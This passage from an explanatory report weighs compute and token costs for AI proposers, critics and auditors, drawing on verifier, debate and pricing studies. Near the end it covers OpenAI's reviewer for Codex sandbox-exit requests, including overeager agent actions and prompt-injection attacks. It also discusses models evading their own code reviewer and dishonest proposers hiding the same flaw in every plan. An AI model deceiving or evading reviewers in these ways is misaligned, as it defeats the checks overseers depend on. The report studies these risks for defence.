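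Repeating a check with the same checker may not lower the rate of false acceptance, however. Suppose a checker accepts each correct proposal 80 percent of the time. It accepts the most plausible fifth of wrong proposals 70 percent of the time and always rejects the rest, so a single check accepts 14 percent of wrong proposals. If the developer runs many checks and follows the majority verdict, every correct proposal is accepted, but so is every plausible wrong one, and the rate of false acceptance rises to 20 percent. False acceptances rise by 43 percent and correct acceptances by only 25 percent. If half of all proposals are correct, the share of accepted proposals that are correct falls from 85 to 83 percent.

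Iyengar found that real model judges had this problem on one set of mathematics questions, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Cheap scores

A checker that only scores proposals leaves almost the whole compute budget for writing them. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter checker of this kind to score proposals from a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring 32 proposals took 2 percent as much compute as writing them. A reasoning checker that read each proposal once took over 50 percent more compute than writing the proposals did.

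On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the proposer was right 51.9 percent of the time with one attempt and 66.6 percent with a majority vote among 32 attempts. Taking the highest-scoring attempt was worse than voting, at 60.8 percent, because a few wrong solutions got very high scores. Weighted voting reached 68.8 percent. Its lead over plain voting is less than one problem, since the contest has only 30, but weighted voting was also ahead on the three other tests.

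Methods that combined scores with voting beat the reasoning checker at budgets below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, roughly the compute needed to write 35 proposals. Above that, two reasoning checks per proposal did better. The small model that produced the scores took under two seconds to score 32 proposals, while the reasoning checker took 57 minutes to check each of them twice.

### Many weak checkers

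Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, spent much more on checking. Their system, Weaver, combines the verdicts of 33 models and gives the more accurate ones more weight. (Their "gap" is the share of questions where a right answer exists but the checkers don't select it.)

To weight the checkers, Weaver has to estimate how accurate each one is, with known answers for only about 1 percent of the questions. It does this by looking at how often the checkers agree. Let π be the share of proposals that are right, and suppose checker i accepts right proposals with probability aᵢ and wrong ones with probability bᵢ. If the checkers' errors are independent, then

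P(i and j both accept) = π aᵢaⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢbⱼ

Weaver measures how often each pair of checkers accepts the same proposal, then estimates the accuracies that best fit all the pairs. For example, if half the proposals are right, two checkers that toss coins will jointly accept 25 percent of proposals, while two that each accept 80 percent of right proposals and 20 percent of wrong ones will jointly accept 34 percent.

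With 100 proposals per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7 percent accuracy across four test sets, compared with 72.2 percent for majority voting. At least one proposal was right on 91.9 percent of questions, so Weaver selected a right answer for most of the questions that had one. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked checkers gave 69.1 percent, less than voting.

The weak point of Weaver's method is its assumption that checkers make independent errors. Two checkers with the same blind spot agree more often, and the method would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

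Weaver also uses a lot of compute. Voting levelled off at 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP here is a billion billion operations), while Weaver kept improving up to 512. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut total compute, including the writing of proposals, by 97.3 percent. The reported cut for checking alone was 99.97 percent. But the small model learned from Weaver's scores on questions from the same test set, so a developer would first have to run all 33 checkers on many similar tasks, which a hospital that moves its records once in twenty years does not have.

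### Checking while the proposer writes

A checker can also intervene before a proposal is finished. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, have the proposer write one reasoning step at a time, and two scoring models assess each step. One estimates the chance V that the step is correct. The other estimates the chance Q that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. The system keeps the step with probability

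w = (V × Q)^α

and otherwise asks for another. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.6, it keeps the step 54 percent of the time when α is 1, but only about 5 percent of the time when α is 5. After five rejections, it picks one of the five steps at random, favouring those with higher w. The proposer writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

The best version of the guided method averaged 63.1 percent on five test sets, compared with 60.7 percent for the best rival method and 56.2 percent for a majority vote among 25 solutions. But the guided method used about 290 trillion operations per problem, while the vote used about 45 trillion. In a smaller test that varied the compute budget, the guided method stayed among the best at nearly every budget.

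Fadeeva and colleagues also tested a search that always kept the steps with the highest V. It averaged 46.0 percent, worse than a single unchecked attempt (47.9 percent), even though it used about 160 times as much compute. Always taking the top score favours steps that the checker overrates, and the more steps the search considers, the more overrated ones it finds. Keeping some randomness in the selection reduces this effect.

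### Why the results conflict

| Study | Checker | Gain over voting | Compute relative to voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhi and colleagues | The proposer's own model, reasoning | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Montgomery and colleagues | A small scoring model, plus voting | 2.2 points | 1.02 times |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 33 models | 15.5 points | 64 to 128 times, at its peak |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Two larger scoring models, plus voting | 6.9 points | 6.5 times |

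Singhi and colleagues and Saad-Falcon and colleagues both found that voting stops improving early and that only checking can use a large compute budget well. Their results therefore conflict less than they seem to, although the first study seems to show that checking is a poor use of compute and the second that it is an excellent one. They still differ on how much a large budget improves results. The likeliest reason is that Singhi and colleagues had a model check its own work, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, used dozens of other models.

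*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this explanation. When DeepSeek-V3.2 checked its own proposals on seven tests, it tied with majority voting on two and did worse on five. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote the proposals. On all seven tests, agreement among three strong models from other families selected better answers than a single checker model did. Those three models may have been better at the problems, so their independence may not account for all of the improvement.

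The proposer's size matters too. Fadeeva and colleagues used a proposer with 1.5 billion parameters and checkers with 7 billion, so each check used a lot of compute compared with another attempt, but the checkers also had knowledge that the proposer lacked. Montgomery and colleagues used a checker smaller than the proposer, and it helped only when combined with voting.

Iyengar tested several fixed rules, including one based on the exponents of Singhi and colleagues, and each fell at least 2.5 points short of the best division in some setting. It worked better to run the models on a small set of tasks with known answers, estimate p, t and f, and calculate the division from those estimates, which came within 0.8 points of the best.

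The right division also varies by problem. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers a score that takes little compute, followed by a reliable check that takes much more, such as a full trial migration. Suppose generating a plan takes 1 unit of compute and a trial takes 10. Half the plans get a high score and pass the trial 30 percent of the time, and the rest pass 2 percent of the time. Testing every plan until one passes takes about 69 units on average, while testing only high-scoring plans takes 40.

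Dughmi and colleagues prove that the policy using the least compute is always to test a plan if its chance of passing is above some threshold, and otherwise to write another. The threshold is usually unknown, so their method starts with a few proposals and tests and gradually increases both until a plan passes. It solved every problem in two test sets. The best fixed division with the same average compute succeeded in 74.4 percent of trials in mathematics and 88 percent in programming. Both sets excluded problems that the proposer had never solved, where no division would have helped.

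### Two stages of checking

A developer who has set aside compute for checking still has to divide it between the critic and the third team. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a method in which one stage suggests possible errors in a proof and a second decides whether each is real. These are the jobs of a critic and a third team that checks objections.

The table gives the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120B caught while wrongly rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones.

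| Method | Putnam contest proofs | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Suggest errors, then check them | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained second stage | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The two-stage method beat voting at every token budget tested. Training the second stage let it catch as many invalid proofs with about a quarter of the compute, though the training did not improve the final result on Hard2Verify. A developer with enough compute for sixteen verdicts on a plan should therefore consider using it to search for specific flaws and check each one.

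### OpenAI's code reviewer

The experiments so far mostly involve choosing among several attempts. In ordinary software work there is usually one proposed change, and the reviewer has to find what is wrong with it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's approach, in which the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, with different instructions and training for each job.

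They expected reviewing to take less compute than writing, because a reviewer can go straight to a suspicious spot and test it. To measure this, they collected serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave a new reviewer different amounts of compute. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used, the new reviewer found a large share of the bugs. More compute mostly reduced false alarms.

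As the budget shrank, the reviewer's recall (the share of known bugs it found) fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. One possible reason is that models' bugs are subtler, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics. Another is that the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots and needs more time to overcome them. In either case, a developer who sets the reviewer's budget by testing on human-written code will set it too low for model-written code.

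The test contains only bugs that an earlier reviewer had already found, so if a bigger budget lets the reviewer find new bugs, they don't count toward its score. The test also excludes any bug that every version of the model overlooks, so recall can be high even if there are many such bugs.

Trębacz and colleagues also chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

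P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, reading any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making if it is more than about 21 percent likely to be right. A far lower chance would be enough for the hospital's allergy records, where a correct objection could save a life.

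Some compute was better used to gather evidence than to think longer. A reviewer that could open the rest of the code and run it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change.

### Separate pressure on proposer and critic

A developer who trains the proposer to win a judge's approval must also decide whether to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any models. It generated a large set of arguments and calculated what would happen if each side chose its best ones.

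1. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 proposals, 50 criticisms of each proposal and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. That makes a tree with 50,000 branches.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each branch and gave the probability that the proposal was correct.
3. The researchers calculated the judge's average score for each proposal, assuming the critic picks the most damaging of m randomly drawn criticisms. With m = 1 the critic is unselective, and a higher m puts more pressure on it to win.
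4. They then assumed that the proposer draws n proposals and picks the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. Finally, they used the known answers to work out how often the chosen proposal was really correct.

The rebuttals had a setting of their own. No new sampling is needed to change these settings, because the chance that best-of-n picks the proposal ranked r out of N, counting up from the worst, is

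(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top proposal out of 50 has a 2 percent chance of being sampled when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10. The same goes for criticisms. If 49 of 50 possible criticisms of a proposal leave the judge 90 percent sure it is correct, and the other leaves the judge 10 percent sure, the proposal's average score is 0.88 with an unselective critic (m = 1) and 0.75 when m is 10.

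Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also used best-of-n to strengthen debaters, but they measured whether the judge became more accurate. Arcadia measured whether the proposer became more accurate, which is what matters if the judge's verdicts serve as a reward in training.

The tasks were programming problems, ARC-AGI puzzles and proofs in the computer language Lean. With no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points. It lowered accuracy on the programs and proofs because the proposer was overfitting to the judge, winning more approval with worse answers. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting on both.

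Making the critic choose its most damaging criticism brought no detectable further gain on any of the three sets, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small one. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, by contrast, nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message.

A follow-up note qualifies the result about the critic. The unselective critic's score was already an average over many criticisms, which helped a great deal. Picking the harshest criticism instead added little, except on programs when there were also rebuttals. So a developer with enough compute for ten criticisms of each proposal should probably still generate them, but average the judge's scores instead of acting on the harshest.

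### What the extra compute could have bought

The debates used more tokens than a proposal alone, so Arcadia also tested giving the proposer extra thinking tokens, as many as the longest criticism and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on the programs and puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs. Lean can check a finished proof with certainty, so a critic is of little use there anyway, except as a test of the method.

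The main experiment used only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong, although 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results. The judge answered in one word, without reasoning first. Best-of-n also applies weaker optimization pressure than training, which could teach a model a trick that fools the judge on every question.

The debaters also ran with reasoning turned off to save compute. A critic would often claim to have found a flaw, work through it, realize it wasn't one and move on to the next. By the time it reached a real flaw, the judge had little reason to believe the critic. Critics that could think before writing might have gained more from selection.

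In five of the ten programming problems, selection did help, because the strongest criticisms contained a specific input on which the program failed. Arcadia prints one example, about a random walk on a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposer's formula gives an average of 6 steps to visit every point. The critic objected that the right answer was 4, and the judge gave the proposal no chance of being correct. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The judge had no room to do the sum and accepted the critic's wrong correction. A third team that checked the arithmetic would have needed very little compute to catch the critic's error.

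### Honest attempts and deliberate flaws

Nearly all these experiments test ways to pick the best of several honest attempts. An honest proposer makes different mistakes on different tries, so generating more proposals helps. A dishonest proposer can put the same flaw in every version. The chance p that a proposal is sound is then zero, and so is the ceiling in Iyengar's formula, however many plans the proposer writes. Majority voting would make things worse, since every version would contain the flaw, and best-of-n would favour whichever version hid it best. An honest proposer's blind spot, such as free-text fields, can also put the same flaw in all 195 plans.

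Trębacz and colleagues mention the risk that a model might learn to get around its own reviewer. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. Comments led to changes 46 percent of the time for code written entirely by the model and 53 percent of the time for human code. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But the reviewer would not comment on a deliberately hidden bug that it missed, so neither figure would include it.

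A developer who worries about deliberate flaws can divide the checking budget by purpose, using brief checks of every plan to choose one and then searching the chosen plan thoroughly for hidden flaws. If the hospital has 195 units of compute, and each plan takes 1 unit to write and 2 to check, it could have five plans written and check each one once for 15 units. The remaining 180 units would be enough for 90 more checks of the chosen plan, or for fewer checks and a trial migration on a copy of the database.

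## What does it cost to run every role on a frontier model?

AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes (its output, including its reasoning) than for the text it reads (its input). A developer can therefore calculate each role's cost from how many tokens it reads and writes.

### Prices in November 2026

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

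| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Batched input | Batched output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
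| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *Claude Haiku 5.5* and, for Opus, *Pricing*. The GPT prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's general price list predates Fable 5.2, so the batch prices for Fable assume its usual 50 percent discount.

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Storing it costs extra. On Fable, new text costs $10 per million tokens if the provider keeps it for five minutes and $16 if it keeps it for an hour (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The batch discount is for customers who submit many requests at once and wait for the results. Anthropic lets customers combine the caching and batch discounts.

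A developer could run Haiku dozens of times for the price of one check by Fable, but Haiku's price jumps once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A Haiku check costs 0.9 cents for 90,000 tokens of input and 5.5 cents for 110,000. The hospital could stay under the limit by splitting its documents between two checks, but then neither check would cover the whole plan.

Price per token can also be a poor guide to price per task. Franzen reports a test in which models write changes to real software projects. Fable averaged $6.72 a task at "High" effort (the effort setting controls how long the model reasons). Opus costs half as much per token, but it needed maximum effort to reach almost the same score and averaged $12.82 a task. Fable at maximum effort averaged $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did at the next-lower setting.

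### Why agents spend so much on reading

An agent works in rounds. It opens a file, runs a test or makes an edit, and in each round the system sends the model the whole history again. The customer therefore pays for a page in the round where the agent first opens it and in every round after that. If each round adds *a* tokens to the history, the total reading after *n* rounds is

a × n(n + 1) / 2

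If each round adds 2,500 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens after 40 rounds. The agent rereads the history every round, so by then it has read about 2 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples that total.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running agents on 500 real software problems, with eight models making four attempts at each. The agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code, and most of those tokens were input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they examined most closely, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though it had the lowest price per token.

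Caching has become cheaper since then, and an output token on Fable 5.2 costs 200 times as much as a cached input token. A full run of Artificial Analysis' tests at maximum effort took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At list prices, the output would cost $11,000, while the input would cost about $5,700 if all of it came from the cache and about $226,000 if none did. Reading therefore still costs more than writing unless about 98 percent of the input comes from the cache.

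The cost is hard to predict because token use varies widely. Bai and colleagues found that attempts by the same model at the same problem could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, though the highest-use attempt of four usually took about twice as many as the lowest. Accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-use attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the highest-use attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their estimates were consistently too low and correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best.

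A developer can limit costs by capping how many tokens each role may use, but a cap is riskier for the critic than for the proposer. A proposer that runs out of tokens leaves a visibly unfinished plan, while a critic that runs out may report no flaws after examining only part of the plan. The critic should therefore also report how much of the plan it examined.

### A bill for three roles

Suppose the proposer reads 2 million tokens for a plan and writes 60,000. The critic reads 200,000 and writes 10,000. The third team audits one plan in ten, reading 300,000 tokens and writing 20,000 each time. These figures count a text again whenever a model rereads it. At the full price of Fable 5.2 or Astra, which is the same, the average plan costs:

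| Role | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | $16.00 | $2.40 | $18.40 |
| Critic | $1.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Third team | $0.24 | $0.08 | $0.32 |
| All three | $17.84 | $2.88 | $20.72 |

The next table shows the cost when some roles use Opus 5.5 instead, which is half the price. In the last column, the critic has to read everything the proposer read, so it reads 2 million tokens instead of 200,000.

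| Roles on the top model | Critic reads 200,000 tokens | Critic rereads everything |
|---|---|---|
| All | $20.72 | $35.12 |
| Proposer only | $19.56 | $26.76 |
| Checkers only | $11.52 | $25.92 |
| None | $10.36 | $17.56 |

A strong critic is cheap as long as it reads little. If every role starts on Opus, moving both checkers to the top model adds $1.16 a plan, while moving the proposer adds $9.20. The difference is larger with Sol as the cheaper model. A plan then costs $18.98 with only the proposer on the top model and $6.92 with only the checkers on it. If the critic has to reread everything, most of this advantage disappears, and upgrading the checkers from Opus costs almost as much as upgrading the proposer.

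The critic is therefore cheap to run only if someone gives it a short selection of the evidence. If the proposer makes the selection, it may leave out whatever it overlooked, such as the free-text field. The hospital could instead let the critic choose which parts of the database to open, or have a simple program draw a sample of patient records for it.

Caching makes rereading much cheaper. Suppose 95 percent of each role's reading on Fable comes from the cache, and the rest costs $10 per million tokens because the provider has to store it. The bill for all three roles then falls from $20.72 to $4.42, of which nearly two-thirds is for writing. Having the critic reread everything adds $1.24 instead of $14.40.

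The savings are easiest to get when the critic runs on the same model as the proposer, because it may be able to reuse text the provider has already processed, while a different model has to process everything from the beginning. The cheapest critic may therefore be a copy of the proposer, but a copy is also the most likely to miss the same errors.

A developer who can't afford the top model as proposer can still use it for occasional advice. Franzen describes a setup in which a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable as a coach when it gets stuck. If an Opus proposer asked for advice five times, and Fable read 50,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 each time, the advice would cost $2.40 without caching. The proposer and coach would then cost $11.60 together, compared with $18.40 for a Fable proposer.

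Other designs can cost far more. Arcadia Alignment's debate experiment cost about $500 a question for the debaters and $3 for the judging. METR's $400,000 investigation of OpenAI's agents cost roughly $300 per transcript.

### Reviewing only some actions

A developer can also save money by checking less. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a certain folder and run commands on the local machine. It needs permission for anything else, such as using the network. Previously, users had to approve each request themselves or turn the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to approve each request, based on what the user wants, the security policy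 and how much harm the action could do.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and at working out what the user wanted, so OpenAI accepted a somewhat weaker reviewer than it could have used.

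Selective review makes a stronger reviewer easier to afford. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in September 2026. If each review reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500, having GPT-5.4 review all 10,000 actions would cost $575. Reviewing only the 720 riskiest would cost about $41 with GPT-5.4 and about $130 with Astra. Having Astra, the best model, review the riskiest actions would therefore cost less than a quarter as much as having the older GPT-5.4 review everything.

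Trębacz and colleagues measured how many dangerous actions the reviewer refused, mostly using artificial cases because real ones are rare:

- It refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes too far in trying to finish its task, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.
- It refused 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions in text the agent reads. This figure covers three kinds of attack. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, it falls to 90.2 percent, although OpenAI thought most of the additional misses weren't serious.
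- On a hard monitoring test, it refused at least one action in 96.1 percent of the cases.

The seven refusals in the snapshot don't show that Auto-review prevented seven accidents. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, it refused about 0.9 percent. At that rate, we would expect it to refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all. Some of those refusals may still have been right, since people sometimes approve commands they don't understand.

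OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and its testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it shouldn't have. OpenAI also doesn't regard it as protection against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, because Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI says those risks need other kinds of monitoring, including of the agent's chain of thought.

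The rule for choosing what to review matters as much as the reviewer. The hospital's proposer could write its entire plan inside a sandbox, so under a rule like OpenAI's, the missing allergies would never reach a reviewer. The hospital would do better to review every step that changes or leaves out patient data.

### The price of waiting

Running three roles in sequence also takes time. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 44.1 minutes per task for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. If the proposer, critic and third team each took that long, a plan would take more than two hours, and longer if the critic sent it back. The effort setting greatly affects time and cost even on a small model. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) gave Haiku the same drawing task at different settings. The task took 7 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent at low effort, compared with just over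 5 minutes and 3.4 cents at maximum effort.

Providers charge more for speed and less for patience. On Fable, a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly costs twice the normal rate, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI offers several speeds for Astra. An audit by the third team, which costs $3.20 at the standard rate, would cost:

| Speed | Price of one audit |
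|---|---|
| Ultrafast (until the end of February 2027) | $9.60 |
| Fast | $6.40 |
| Standard | $3.20 |
| Within 2 hours | $2.24 |
| Within 8 hours | $1.92 |
| Batch | $1.60 |

The discounts help when results can wait overnight, as with an audit for a hospital that spends weeks preparing a migration. They are of little use for something like Auto-review, where a coding agent has to stop and wait before each risky command.

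People's time usually costs more than any of this. If a user spent one minute on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the work would take 12 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $720, more than five times the estimated cost of having Astra review them.

Users would also become less attentive. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval requests lead people to approve things without understanding them or to turn the restrictions off. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python". Human checks can therefore take a lot of users' time and catch few problems, even though they add nothing to the AI bill.

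The same applies to false objections. If the head of IT's time costs $100 an hour and she spends 15 minutes on a false objection, the hospital loses $25, which is more than the $20.72 it costs to run every role on the top model. A better critic would pay for itself if it spared her one such objection per plan.

### When an audit is worth its price

An audit is worth buying if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its price plus the expected cost of false alarms:

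q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × a

Here q is the chance that a plan still has a serious flaw after passing the critic, d is the chance that the audit detects the flaw, and L is the loss if the flaw goes undetected. The price of the audit is c, the chance that it wrongly flags a sound plan is f, and the cost of handling a false alarm is a.

Suppose 2 percent of plans have a surviving flaw, the audit detects 60 percent of those flaws, and each missed flaw costs $10,000. The audit then prevents an average loss of $120 per plan. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound plans, and each false alarm costs $200, false alarms cost an average of $9.80 per plan. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to about $110 per plan for the audit.

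The third team's audit costs $3.20 on Fable or Astra, far below that limit. On these figures, a developer that audits only one plan in ten loses an average of $107 for every audit it skips. The audit stops being worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 plan in 450 has a surviving flaw, and at that point false alarms account for three-quarters of its cost. A developer might still audit only some plans if nobody has time to examine all the alarms, and it should then choose the plans most likely to contain a serious flaw.

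The same reasoning shows when to pay for a better auditor. Each percentage point increase in detection is worth $2.00 per plan, and each percentage point reduction in false alarms is worth $1.96. Moving the audit from Opus to Fable costs $1.60 more, so it pays if detection improves by one point. Moving it from Haiku, where it costs about 20 cents, to Fable costs $3.00 more and pays if detection improves by a point and a half. For plans with this much at stake, the price difference is small enough that a developer should choose the auditor mainly on test results.

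A better critic lowers the value of the audit. If the critic cuts the share of flawed plans that get through from 2 percent to 1 percent, the most the developer should pay for an audit falls from $110 to about $50. The audit's value falls even more when mistakes cost less. For a plan where a missed flaw would cost only $1,000, such as the canteen's website, the audit would prevent an average loss of $12 and cost $13 including false alarms, so the hospital should skip it.

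The hardest number to estimate is d. A developer who worries mainly about deliberately hidden flaws needs a separate estimate for them, because an auditor that detects 60 percent of honest mistakes may detect almost none of the hidden flaws.
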